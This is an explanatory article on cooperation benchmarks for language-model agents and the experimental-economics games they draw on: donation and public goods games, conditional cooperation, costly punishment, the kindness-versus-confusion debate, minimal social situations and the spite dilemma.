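# Cooperation benchmarks for AI agents and the social-dilemma experiments behind them

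## What makes cooperation costly, free or profitable

A cooperation benchmark is a standard task with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to test whether AI agents help one another, keep up a shared resource or work as a team. The agents are programs that act over several turns. In most recent benchmarks, each one is a large language model with a role, a memory and a list of permitted actions. Many earlier tests that put AI programs together were contests, at chess, Go, poker or StarCraft, in which one side's win was the other's loss. A cooperation benchmark has to include a way for both sides to gain. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how well an agent finds and uses chances for mutual gain, including with partners it has not met before.

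The word "cooperative" covers tasks with very different incentives. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), a survey of agent tests, lists both GovSim and Collab-Overcooked under that heading. GovSim is a simulation in which agents manage a fishery, a pasture or a pollution problem. An agent that overfishes gets more fish, at least in the short term. In Collab-Overcooked, a game in which agents cook together, an agent gains nothing by keeping back the onions. Refusals to help therefore need different explanations in the two tasks, because helping affects the helper's own payoff differently. Two small games from experimental economics are enough to work out these differences in payoff.

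### A favour between two players

In the donation game two players decide, at the same moment, whether to help each other. Helping costs the helper c and gives the partner b. Each player's payoff is

own payoff = b (if the partner helps) − c (if I help)

If only one player helps, the helper loses c and the partner gains b. If both help, each earns b − c. If neither helps, each earns 0. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models, uses a version in which a player gives up 1 point to give the other 2. Each player starts with 1 point, so both end with 2 if they help each other and 1 if neither helps. If only one helps, the helper ends with 0 and the other with 3.

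In game theory, a dominant choice gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. In the donation game, a player who refuses always saves c, so refusing is dominant whenever c is above zero, and mutual refusal is the only equilibrium. Both players then earn 0, but would each earn b − c if both cooperated.

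A prisoner's dilemma, which economists and psychologists have run with people since the 1950s, is a game defined by the order of its four payoffs. Taking help without returning it gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual help, mutual refusal, and helping without being helped. In the donation game, where b is the benefit of receiving help and c is the cost of giving it, this order is b > b − c > 0 > −c. It holds exactly when b > c > 0, the condition that *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph* (2023) sets for the dilemma. More broadly, a social dilemma is a situation with any number of players in which each gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

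As c rises towards b, the joint gain from helping disappears. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes cooperation in that limit as a pure transfer from one player to the other, so the players together lose nothing if they don't cooperate. When c falls to zero, the joint gain is at its largest and players no longer have a reason to refuse. If c is negative, which in practice means that somebody pays the helper a bonus, a self-interested player would help.

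The payoffs discussed so far are for a single round. When the same players meet again, a player who refuses to help in one round can lose the partner's help in a later one. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coopshift* that this loss can outweigh the immediate gain.

### Tokens in a common pot

The public goods game extends the favour to a group. Each of N players receives the same endowment of tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all N players, whoever paid. Each player's payoff is

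own payoff = endowment − own contribution + (r/N) × (sum of all contributions)

The fraction r/N is the marginal per-capita return (MPCR), the amount a contributor gets back from each token contributed. The contributor therefore loses 1 − r/N on each token. Every other player also receives r/N, so the group gets r in total. When r lies between 1 and N, each contribution makes the group richer but the giver poorer, so the game is a social dilemma. A player who takes a share of the pot without contributing is free-riding. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) states the same condition in terms of the MPCR, which must lie strictly between 1/N and 1.

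The multiplier by itself gives little idea of the temptation. An r of 1.6 returns 0.4 of a token to each member of a group of four, but only 0.16 to each member of a group of ten. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, built their experiments around this distinction and examined the individual's return and the number of people as separate matters. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports games in groups of 10 and of 100 with an MPCR of 0.3 in both, which implies multipliers of 3 and 30. Contributing nothing is the dominant choice in either group. (Usage varies. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) applies the name "marginal per capita return" to r itself, so a reader who compares figures across papers should check which number is meant.)

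In a public goods game with N players and multiplier r, a player who contributes one token loses 1 − r/N and gives each of the other N − 1 players r/N. One round is therefore equivalent to every player playing a donation game with every other player. With four players and r = 1.6, the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 0.4 each. In each of the three donation games, the contributor's cost is 0.2 and the partner's benefit is 0.4, which makes each game a prisoner's dilemma.

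### Four players with twenty tokens each

*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes an experiment in which volunteers from a German university played in groups of four. Each player had 20 units, and contributions to a shared pot were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each player receives 32. If one player keeps their 20 units and the others contribute everything, the pot of 60 becomes 96 and each player receives 24, which leaves the free-rider with 44.

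Under the same formula, a lone contributor's 20 tokens become 32, which are split equally among the four players. The contributor ends with 8 tokens and the others with 28 each. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20. In each case, a player ends with 12 more tokens by keeping the 20 than by contributing them (44 against 32 if the other three contribute, 20 against 8 if none of them do), because a player loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed.

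Raising the multiplier reduces the loss from giving. *Understanding Individual Differences in Domain-General Prosociality* reports a study that raised it while keeping the group size and endowment the same. A participant who gave 20 units while the other three gave none lost 14 of them at a multiplier of 1.2 and only 4 at 3.2. With four players and a multiplier of 4, the MPCR is 1, so the giver gets back the whole token and each of the others gets a token as well.

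| What the four players do | r = 1.6 (MPCR 0.4) | r = 4 (MPCR 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 each | 80 each |
| Three contribute, one holds back | 44 for the one, 24 for the others | 80 for the one, 60 for the others |
| One contributes, three hold back | 8 for the one, 28 for the others | 20 for the one, 40 for the others |
| Nobody contributes | 20 each | 20 each |

In the right-hand column, a player gets 80 if the other three contribute and 20 if they keep everything, whatever the player does. Since no one can gain by changing their own choice, every combination of choices is an equilibrium. That includes the one in which all four keep their tokens and the group gets 80 in total instead of the 320 it could have had. A self-interested player's choice was predictable at r = 1.6, but here it isn't. Something else has to decide it, and a very slight influence may be enough, such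 as a kind thought, an instruction, a habit from games in which contributing lowers a player's own payoff, or confusion about the rules.

A player may also hold back in order to finish first. At r = 4, the player who holds back still has 80 tokens, but the other three fall to 60, which puts that player 20 ahead. The lead is the same at r = 1.6, where the free-rider has 44 and the others have 24, because everyone draws the same share from the pot and players in a group can differ only in what they kept. At r = 4 holding back brings only the lead, but at r = 1.6 it also earns the player 12 more tokens, so an observer cannot tell which of the two the player wanted.

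In models of whole populations, too, helpers can earn less than non-helpers even when helping is free. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) finds that in a population of N people who play the donation game with one another, helpers earn on average c + b/(N − 1) less than non-helpers. When helping is free (c = 0), a gap of b/(N − 1) remains, because a helper can receive the benefit b from everyone except himself. So in a model where the better-earning behaviour spreads, free help would still become less common, slowly in a large population and faster in a small one.

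Spite usually means withholding a benefit from others to stay ahead of them, with no gain in one's own payoff. *The “Spite” Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments* (Saijo and Nakamura, 1995) used the term for people who seemed to put their ranking ahead of their earnings. When withholding doesn't change a player's own payoff, a player who withholds may be indifferent rather than spiteful, and an experimenter needs more than one payoff table to tell the two apart.

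### Four kinds of test

Tests of cooperation fall into four kinds, depending on how helping affects the helper's score. The table uses the same group of four and 20 tokens, and shows the case where one player doesn't contribute but the other three do.

| Kind of test | Private cost of one token | The player who holds back gets | The other three get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping costs (r = 1.6) | 0.6 | 44 instead of 32 | 24 |
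| Helping is free (r = 4) | 0 | 80 either way | 60 |
| Helping pays (r = 5) | −0.25, a gain | 95 instead of 100 | 75 |
| All share one reward (r = 1.6, earnings pooled and split) | −0.15, a gain | 29 instead of 32 | 29 |

Most of the well-known experiments belong in the top row, and AI researchers use almost the same payoff calculations. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of norms in groups of language models, uses an MPCR of 0.4 in its main simulations, as in the worked example. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) presents the game to a model as a story about a water-cleaning project, with four players who have $20 each and a "50% return rate", which is an MPCR of 0.5. An agent that plays one such round for its own payoff and keeps its money has made no error. Its refusal to contribute is evidence about its goals, or the goals its instructions gave it,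 but provides little evidence about its skill.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests language-model agents on a task in which helping is free. An agent that sends a piece of information keeps its own copy and its revenue does not change, so the payoffs give it no reason to send or refuse. The instructions give it a reason to send, because they tell every agent to maximize the revenue of the whole group. In tests of this sort, "free" describes only how helping affects the agent's own revenue; the prompt sets the agent's goal separately.

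When the MPCR rises above 1, a contributor gets back more than the token paid in. Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007) ran a public goods experiment in China with a high and a low return, and full contribution is the only equilibrium at the high one. A player who holds back there loses money, 5 tokens in the table, so spite or a mistake could explain the choice but indifference could not. Yadav and colleagues also made cooperation profitable in one condition of their task, by paying the sender a small bonus for each piece of information shared.

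Under a shared reward, all partners receive the same score. In the bottom row, the four players pool their final earnings and split them evenly. A player who holds back lowers the total from 128 to 116 and receives the same quarter of it as everyone else. Players therefore have no reason to hold back out of greed or spite, and a team that does badly has most likely failed to plan, communicate or execute. Molho and Balliet make a related point about people in *Navigating Interdependent Social Situations*. It helps to know whether a partner means well when interests conflict, but the partner's competence and experience should be the better guide to their behavior when interests coincide.

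## Public goods games with people

Economists usually run the public goods game with students in a laboratory, for real money and over several rounds. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) ran it on paper with economics students, 20 to a room and in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, a student received 60 tokens and chose how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. A token was worth one cent if kept, and paid half a cent to each member of the group if put in the pot, a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.5. After each round, students received a private report showing the group's total and their own earnings, but not what any other person had given. They could not discuss their decisions. A session lasted about 50 minutes, and students earned $8.68 on average.

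The computer also drew new groups of five before every round. In a group that stays together, a selfish player might contribute early on to keep the others contributing, then stop near the end. Random regrouping removes most of that incentive. Experimenters call players in fixed groups "partners" and players who are regrouped each round "strangers". Under either arrangement, a player who wants only money, and believes everyone else does too, should contribute nothing in any round.

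### How much people contribute

People contribute about half of their tokens at first and less in later rounds. Andreoni, citing Isaac and Walker's experiments, reports that contributions usually fall to 15 to 25 percent by the tenth round. In his own standard game, they fell from 56 percent of the tokens to 26.5 percent. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 experiments in which the average first-round contribution was between 40 and 60 percent. In the final round of those experiments, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

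Contributions decline steeply, but the theory that players are selfish doesn't predict the high initial contributions or the people who still give at the end (22 of Andreoni's 40 in the standard game). Reputation can't be the whole explanation either, because strangers contribute too.

*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies with 711 groups to find out which features of the experiment affect contributions. Contributions were higher when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was higher, participants could communicate, groups stayed together, the instructions framed the decision positively, or the participants were children. They were lower when players had unequal endowments, had taken part in such an experiment before, or were asked to guess what the others would contribute.

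The effect of the MPCR is hard to explain if people are selfish, because players earn the most by contributing nothing at any MPCR below 1. People evidently consider how much money they lose by contributing, as well as whether they lose any. Most of this evidence comes from repeated games. In one-time games, *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found no significant rise in contributions at higher MPCRs, so the effect may appear only once players have some experience of the game.

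Larger groups don't necessarily cooperate less. Isaac and Walker found that they did when the MPCR fell as the group grew, as it does when more people share the same good. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, then tested groups of 4 to 100 people and varied the MPCR separately from group size. According to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 cooperated more than groups of 4 and 10 when the MPCR was 0.3, but size made no significant difference when it was 0.75.

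Concern for others could explain the result at 0.3. A token costs its giver 0.7 in any of these groups, but it gives the other members a total of 0.9 in a group of 4 and 29.7 in a group of 100. But the same reasoning predicts an effect of group size at 0.75, where the experimenters found none.

### People who contribute if others do

Another problem with simple theories of generosity is that they predict fixed contributions. As *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out, a person who cares about the others' earnings or enjoys giving should contribute the same amount in the standard game however much the others contribute. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) tested this directly in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* with 44 students in Zurich, none of them economists, who played in groups of four with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4.

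Each student made two decisions. One was an ordinary contribution. For the other, the student filled in a 21-row table stating how much they would contribute for each whole-number average the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then picked one student in each group whose table would count, while the other three were bound by their ordinary contributions. If those three had given 4, 6 and 8 tokens, for example, the computer would look up the fourth student's entry for the average, 6. If that entry was 5, the fourth student contributed 5 tokens and the pot held 23.

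The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A selfish student should have written zero in all 21 rows, and 13 of the 44 did. Another 22, half of the group, were conditional cooperators, meaning that they contributed more when the others' average contribution was higher. Six students raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 and then lowered them again, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

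Only four students matched the others exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the average they were responding to, and just 11.9 percent of the entries in their tables were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues use this shortfall, together with the free-riders, to explain why contributions fall over repeated rounds. In a group with one free-rider, for example, the other three members might each start at 10 tokens and then give exactly what the rest of the group gave on average in the round before. Each of the three gives 6.7 tokens in the second round, because the free-rider's zero is part of the average, then 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. Their contributions fall even though none of them has become less willing to cooperate. The fall would be faster if they also gave a little less than the average, as most of the conditional cooperators in Zurich did.

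The explanation assumes that people's tables stay the same as they gain experience. When Fischbacher and colleagues asked the students to fill in a hypothetical table afterwards, their answers had barely changed, but the students had played only one round by then.

### Paying to punish free-riders

In the standard game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free-rider only by contributing less, which also hurts the other cooperators. Fehr and Gächter let players punish individual group members. Their 112 students in Zurich played in groups of four with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some played as partners and others as strangers. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could then assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others.

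Each point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings from that round. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three, and up to 30 for ten. If three players contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the free-rider has 44 tokens and the others have 24 each, as in the worked example of the previous section. If each of the three then spends 2 tokens to give the free-rider two points, the free-rider loses 60 percent of the 44 tokens and ends with 17.6, well below the 32 that full cooperation would have brought. The punishers end with 22 each.

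A selfish player would never pay to punish others in a group that is about to dissolve. Selfish players who knew this about each other would ignore the threat of punishment and contribute as little as they would without it. An earlier working paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999), gives the detailed results.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
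|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. Among partners, 82.5 percent of players contributed all 20 tokens in the final round with punishment, and 53 percent of the same players contributed nothing in the final round without it. In one group of four, everyone contributed all 20 tokens in the final round with punishment and nothing in the final round without it.

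The further a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the more the others punished that player. Someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received a mean of 6.8 punishment points and lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Players who gave more than the average were sometimes punished too, but much less.

The high contributions in the rounds with punishment are weak evidence of generosity, because a player who expects to lose two-thirds of the round's income for free-riding may earn more by contributing. The punishment itself is the evidence of a social motive, especially among strangers, who paid to punish people they would probably never meet again. Confusion is also a poor explanation for the punishment, since a person who didn't understand the game would have no obvious reason to punish in proportion to the shortfall in contributions.

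### Kindness or confusion: payment by rank

In the standard public goods game, a selfish player gives zero. Nobody can give less than that, so a selfish player who misunderstands the rules can err only by giving too much, which looks like cooperation. Ledyard's 1995 survey of the field found no consensus on what drives people's behavior in these games, and Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private Costs and Public Benefits*, still listed altruism, reciprocity and confusion as candidates. Likewise, if a language model contributes half of its tokens, an observer can't tell from that alone whether it is cooperating or confused.

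Andreoni removed the reasons for kindness to see how much giving was left. He kept the tokens, the pot and the ten rounds, but paid one set of 40 students by their rank. In each round, the highest earner in each group of five received 95 cents, and the others received 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents in order. The five payments always add up to $4.00, so contributing could no longer make the group richer and could only lower the contributor's rank. A student who understood this had almost no reason to contribute, and Andreoni counted those who did as confused.

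Students paid by rank also learn their rank, and knowing it might change their behavior. Andreoni therefore told another 40 students their rank but paid them in the usual way. The two conditions differed only in how he paid the students, so if those paid in the usual way contributed and those paid by rank did not, kindness was the likely reason. A third group of 40 played the standard game.

In an average round, 72 percent of students in the standard game contributed something, compared with 57 percent of those who only learned their rank and 25.5 percent of those whose pay depended on it. Andreoni used these figures to attribute 33 percent of cooperative choices to confusion and 43 percent to kindness. The remaining cooperation, roughly 23 percent, disappeared when students merely learned their rank, and could reflect either kindness or confusion. Learning their rank may have cleared up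 a misunderstanding, but it may also have led kind students to focus on finishing first. Confusion therefore accounts for between 33 and 57 percent of cooperative choices, which Andreoni rounds to "about half".

These are shares of people who gave anything, so a student who gave one token counts as much as one who gave 60. The split between confusion and kindness looks less certain when measured in tokens. Students gave 44.1 percent of their tokens in the standard game, 22.8 percent when they learned their rank and 12.6 percent when they competed for rank. By the same subtraction, confusion explains about 28 percent of the tokens given in the standard game and kindness explains 23 percent, while nearly half could be due to either.

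The mix of confusion and kindness also changed over time. Confusion accounted for 81 percent of cooperative choices in the first round, 27 percent in the fifth and 14 percent in the tenth. Kindness rose to 60 percent by the middle of the game and then fell. Andreoni suggested that people first learn how the game works, then try to cooperate, and give up when others don't follow. If so, the later part of the decline in cooperation came from disappointment rather than learning.

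His method can misclassify kindness as confusion. One student who was paid by rank answered the questions about the incentives correctly but still gave away all his tokens in the later rounds, to "give others a chance". Payment by rank is also harder to understand than ordinary payment, and may have caused additional confusion.

### Kindness or confusion: computers as partners

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) compared people playing with each other to people playing with computers. Twenty students at the University of Arizona played the standard game in fixed groups of four, with 50 tokens a round and a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.5. Another 32 students played under the same payoff rules, but each was grouped with three computers, so no other person could benefit from their contributions.

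The students in this condition knew that their partners were computers. Before each decision, they learned how many tokens the computers would contribute, and they knew from the instructions that nothing they did could change that amount. The human groups had contributed an average of 124 tokens in the first round, so the three computers together contributed three-quarters of that, or 93 tokens. Fixing the computers' contributions in advance ruled out the hope of encouraging a partner to give more, and Houser and Kurzban counted whatever the students still contributed as confusion.

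Students contributed 52.8 percent of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6 percent when playing with computers. The second figure is 54 percent of the first, so on this measure too, confusion accounts for about half of contributions.

| Share of tokens contributed | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni, standard game | 44.1% | 56.0% | 26.5% |
| Andreoni, students learn their rank | 22.8% | 45.8% | 9.0% |
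| Andreoni, payment by rank | 12.6% | 32.7% | 5.4% |
| Houser and Kurzban, human partners | 52.8% | 62% | 51% |
| Houser and Kurzban, computer partners | 28.6% | 46% | 14% |

The two experiments point to different causes of the decline. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, contributions fell by 32 percentage points over the ten rounds when subjects played with computers, but by only 11 when they played with people. Houser and Kurzban concluded that shrinking confusion could explain all of the decline in the human groups. If so, the part of contributions that they attribute to social motives must have grown from 16 points in the first round to 37 in the last, which is hard to reconcile with Andreoni's account of kindness giving way to frustration. The results may differ partly because Andreoni's students met new partners each round, while Houser and Kurzban's five human groups stayed together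 and cooperated unusually well throughout. Five groups are also a small sample for a general conclusion about how cooperation declines.

A token given to a computer isn't necessarily a mistake. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that a student might have wanted to save the experimenters money or avoid looking greedy, or might not have believed the instructions. But announcing the computers' contribution may have made the incentives easier to see than they were in the human groups, in which case the experiment understates confusion. The experiment also depends on people being equally confused whether their partners are humans or computers.

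### The dispute since 2013

Burton-Chellew and West argued in 2013 that concern for others does not explain contributions in these games, and researchers have since extended the argument to conditional cooperation. In most experiments, participants learn after each round what their group contributed and what they earned. Someone who then contributes less may be responding to the others' selfishness, or may have noticed that they earn more by keeping their tokens. Contributions fall in much the same way whether the cause is Fischbacher and colleagues' downward spiral or participants gradually becoming less confused.

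Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland. Contributions declined more when people saw their own payoffs, as expected if they were learning how to earn more. This is a more direct test of why contributions decline than Andreoni's or Houser and Kurzban's, because it changes what people can learn while they play. It does not explain why some people keep giving after many rounds.

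Those who defend social preferences reply that participants understand the game if the experimenter explains it properly. Wang and colleagues made this case in 2024 with a modified version of an experiment by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West. Participants could play only after correctly answering every question in a quiz about the incentives. Wang and colleagues then classified only 2.5 percent of participants in one study and 4 percent in another as misunderstanding the game, too few to account for the contributions.

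*Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reaches a different conclusion from the same data. In the second study, 74 percent of the participants gave a wrong answer to the comprehension question from the original experiment, even though they had just passed the quiz. The pattern of increasing contributions also appeared when the partners were computers, where there is nobody to be fair to. The gap between 4 and 74 percent comes from the choice of question, so a low rate of confusion is hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenters asked.

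Correct answers to control questions are weak evidence that participants understood the game, though earlier results are often defended on that basis. All 44 of Fischbacher and colleagues' students solved ten control questions before filling in their tables, but someone can calculate a payoff correctly and still not see which choice pays best. Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 percent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and contributions did not look random. This rules out blind choices, but people who wrongly believed that matching others earns the most money would also contribute in an orderly pattern.

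Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object to the study's design. Wang and colleagues credit their ten questions and the feedback on them for the low level of confusion, but they had no comparison group that received the shorter instructions of earlier studies, so nobody can tell how much confusion the extra teaching removed, or whether contributions would fall as confusion did.

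## Human experiments in which cooperating costs nothing

In the public goods experiments described so far, every token contributed cost the giver money. Psychologists and economists have also run games in which helping leaves the helper's own earnings unchanged or raises them. A selfish player then has no reason to refuse, yet people still don't help every time. Some don't know which of their actions helps, and others seem to mind when somebody else does better.

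### Two buttons and an unseen partner

In 1956 Sidowski, Wyckoff and Tabory paired people and seated the partners in separate rooms, each with electrodes attached to one hand. Neither partner knew that the other existed. Each person had two buttons and a points counter, and tried to collect points and avoid electric shocks. One button gave their partner points, and the other gave their partner a shock. Each person's own points and shocks depended only on what their partner pressed.

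Psychologists call this payoff structure mutual fate control. They call the experiment a minimal social situation when players know which buttons they can press but not what the buttons do.

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 helps | Both get a reward | Player 1 gets a penalty, player 2 a reward |
| Player 1 harms | Player 1 gets a reward, player 2 a penalty | Both get a penalty |

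The two-player minimal social situation is the donation game with a cost of zero. Colman, Pulford and colleagues point out in *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations* that all four outcomes are equilibria, so self-interest favors neither button in a single round.

Pairs nevertheless learned to help each other. Later experimenters, including Kelley and colleagues in 1962, replaced the shocks with negative points and got similar results. According to Colman and colleagues, players in these early studies typically chose the helpful button about 75 percent of the time after 200 rounds. Interviews afterwards showed that the players had not guessed they had a partner.

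Thibaut and Kelley suggested in 1959 that players repeat a choice after a reward and switch after a penalty. Game theorists now call this rule "win-stay, lose-shift". If both players follow it, they are helping each other by the third round, whatever they chose first.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both help | Both help | Both help |
| Both harm | Both help | Both help |
| One helps, the other harms | Both harm | Both help |

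In the bottom row, one player helps and the other harms. The player who helped receives a penalty and switches to the harmful button, while the player who harmed receives a reward and stays with it. They now harm each other, so both receive a penalty and switch to helping. From then on, each gets a reward every round and has no reason to change. The players can reach this outcome without being kind or knowing that another player exists.

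Real pairs took far longer than three rounds to settle on helping every time, and most never did. If players used the rule at all, they used it loosely.

### Why larger groups don't learn to help

The game extends to more players if they sit in a circle and each one's choice rewards or penalizes the neighbor on the right. Coleman, Colman and Thomas proved in 1990 that the rule then works for some group sizes and fails for others.

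This can be shown by writing 0 for a helpful choice and 1 for a harmful one. A player who follows the rule keeps the old choice if the neighbor on the left chose 0 and switches if that neighbor chose 1. The player's new choice is therefore the sum of both players' old choices, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. After two rounds, each player's choice equals their original choice plus that of the person two places to the left, because the choice of the person in between is added twice and cancels out. After four rounds, it equals their original choice plus that of the person four places to the left. In a group of four, that person is the same player, so the original choice is added to itself, which gives 0. All four players therefore help from the fifth round on, whatever they chose at first.

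The same argument works for groups of 8, 16 or any other power of two. It fails for a group of three, which reaches full cooperation only if all three players start with the same choice, a one-in-four chance. In a group of six, only 4 of the 64 possible starting combinations lead to full cooperation.

Colman and colleagues tested these predictions with 85 students at the University of Leicester. Each student pressed one of two keys 200 times and received 5 pence or nothing after each press, depending on which key the neighbor had pressed. The program inserted random delays so that students wouldn't notice the computer waiting for other people, and none guessed that anyone else was involved.

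| Share of helpful choices | Rounds 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of two | 57% | 59% | 65% | 67% |
| Five groups of three | 50% | 53% | 49% | 51% |
| Five groups of four | 50% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Five groups of six | 55% | 56% | 58% | 56% |

Only the pairs improved, and only modestly. Their improvement was not statistically significant in a comparison of the four blocks of rounds (p = 0.09), but it was significant in a time-series analysis, which is better suited to this kind of data. The groups of four should have been cooperating fully by round five, but they did no better than people who pressed keys at random.

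The students' responses to reward and penalty suggest why. After a reward, students in pairs switched keys 29 percent of the time in the first 50 rounds and 16 percent in the last 50. After a round without a reward, students in groups of every size kept the same key about half the time, as they would by chance. So they followed the rule fairly well after a reward but hardly at all without one.

If one player in a pair presses the wrong key, the rule restores mutual help within two further rounds. In a group of four, recovery can take four rounds, and somebody will probably make another error before then. Colman and colleagues simulated players who initially broke the rule 20 percent of the time after a reward and 50 percent of the time otherwise, with errors becoming rarer as the game went on. The simulated pairs rose to 67 percent helpful choices, while the groups of four ended at 51 percent.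 Colman and colleagues chose the error rates that best fitted the experiment, so the close match for pairs is expected. The difference between group sizes is more informative, because the same error rates produced learning in pairs and almost none in groups of four.

Telling the players about each other did not increase cooperation much either. In a second experiment, 45 students at a sixth-form college learned that their computers were linked and that others might affect their payments. There were only five informed pairs, and they chose the helpful key 60 percent of the time in the last 50 rounds, slightly less often than the uninformed pairs. Groups of three and four showed no sustained improvement.

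In a third experiment, players could talk for up to a minute after every ten rounds, and after round 30 they were told that their choices affected one another. Pairs reached 80 percent cooperation by the last ten of the 50 rounds. Groups of three jumped from 43 percent to 76 percent after being told, mainly because two groups worked out the game and cooperated perfectly. Groups of four stayed near 50 percent. In a fourth experiment, a helpful choice by the neighbor earned a player £1 and a harmful one cost 50 pence. The higher pay gave players more reason to work out the rules but no more information about them, and groups of three and four still didn't learn to cooperate.

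A harmful choice in these games is therefore not evidence of ill will, because the players didn't know which key helped and could only infer it from their own results. The 50 percent rate in the groups of four doesn't show that people are indifferent to one another, since these players never had a chance to choose between helping and refusing.

### The spite dilemma

The experimenter gives players in a public goods game a table of payoffs, which players in the minimal social situation don't have. Saijo and Nakamura used a public goods game to study what people do when contributing is the most profitable choice.

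In a 1991 experiment at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, students in groups of seven each received 10 units per round and decided how many to invest in a common pot. The marginal per-capita return (MPCR) was 0.7 for ten rounds and 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for another ten. At the higher return, investing everything paid best. Half of the groups started with the low return and half with the high return. After each round, an experimenter wrote the group's total on the blackboard and the students looked up their payoffs.

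Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007), in *The Spite Dilemma Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 56 students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and compared them with students from the Japanese sessions. In the payoff table for the high return, each player earns 1,200 points if all seven invest everything. If one player keeps all 10 units while the other six invest everything, that player earns 1,149 points and the others earn 1,029 each. Holding back therefore reduces the player's own earnings by 51 points and each of the others' by 171, which puts the player 120 points ahead of them.

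When the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is above 1, a player earns the most by investing everything but has the best chance of finishing first by investing nothing. Saijo and Nakamura called this conflict the spite dilemma. When the MPCR is below 1, both aims favor keeping the money.

| Average investment, out of 10 units | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| MPCR 0.7, played first | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| MPCR 0.7, played second | 2.2 | 3.6 |
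| MPCR 1.43, played first | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| MPCR 1.43, played second | 7.5 | 9.0 |

The Japanese students who began with the high return kept more than 40 percent of their units, although every unit they kept lowered their own earnings. The students in Tsukuba also departed further from the selfish choice at the high return, where it was to invest, than at the low return, where it was to keep. Mistakes could explain why students invested too little at the high return and too much at the low return, but Saijo and Nakamura took the larger gap at the high return as a sign that many students cared most about their rank.

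### Spite or error?

At the high return, players lost about 5 points for each unit they wrongly kept, compared with 9 points for each unit they wrongly invested at the low return. In Shanghai, a student who kept everything while the others invested everything lost the equivalent of about three US cents in that round. If people are more careless when they have less to lose, they will stray further from the selfish choice at the high return even if nobody is spiteful.

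That explanation doesn't fit the Chinese students, who had the same incentives but did the opposite. They invested 1.0 to 2.6 units too few at the high return and 3.6 to 4.1 units too many at the low one. The cost of a mistake can't by itself explain both patterns, so the students in the two countries must have differed in something else, such as how much they cared about rank or how well they understood the task.

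The order of play gives some support to the explanation that students held back by mistake. In both countries, students who had already played ten rounds at the low return invested more at the high return than students who started with it. Practice reduces mistakes, while a wish to finish first should be present in either order. But investments did not rise significantly over the ten high-return rounds, as they should have if inexperience were the main problem.

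Saijo and colleagues also examined how students responded to what the others had invested in the previous round. They let the estimated response differ when a student invested 6 units or less at the high return, and the Japanese students' response was significantly lower in those cases. They read this as a tendency to spite others. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the corresponding estimate for the Chinese students was slightly larger, though not statistically significant. The test also groups decisions by the investments it is meant to explain, which would push the estimate below zero even if nobody were spiteful.

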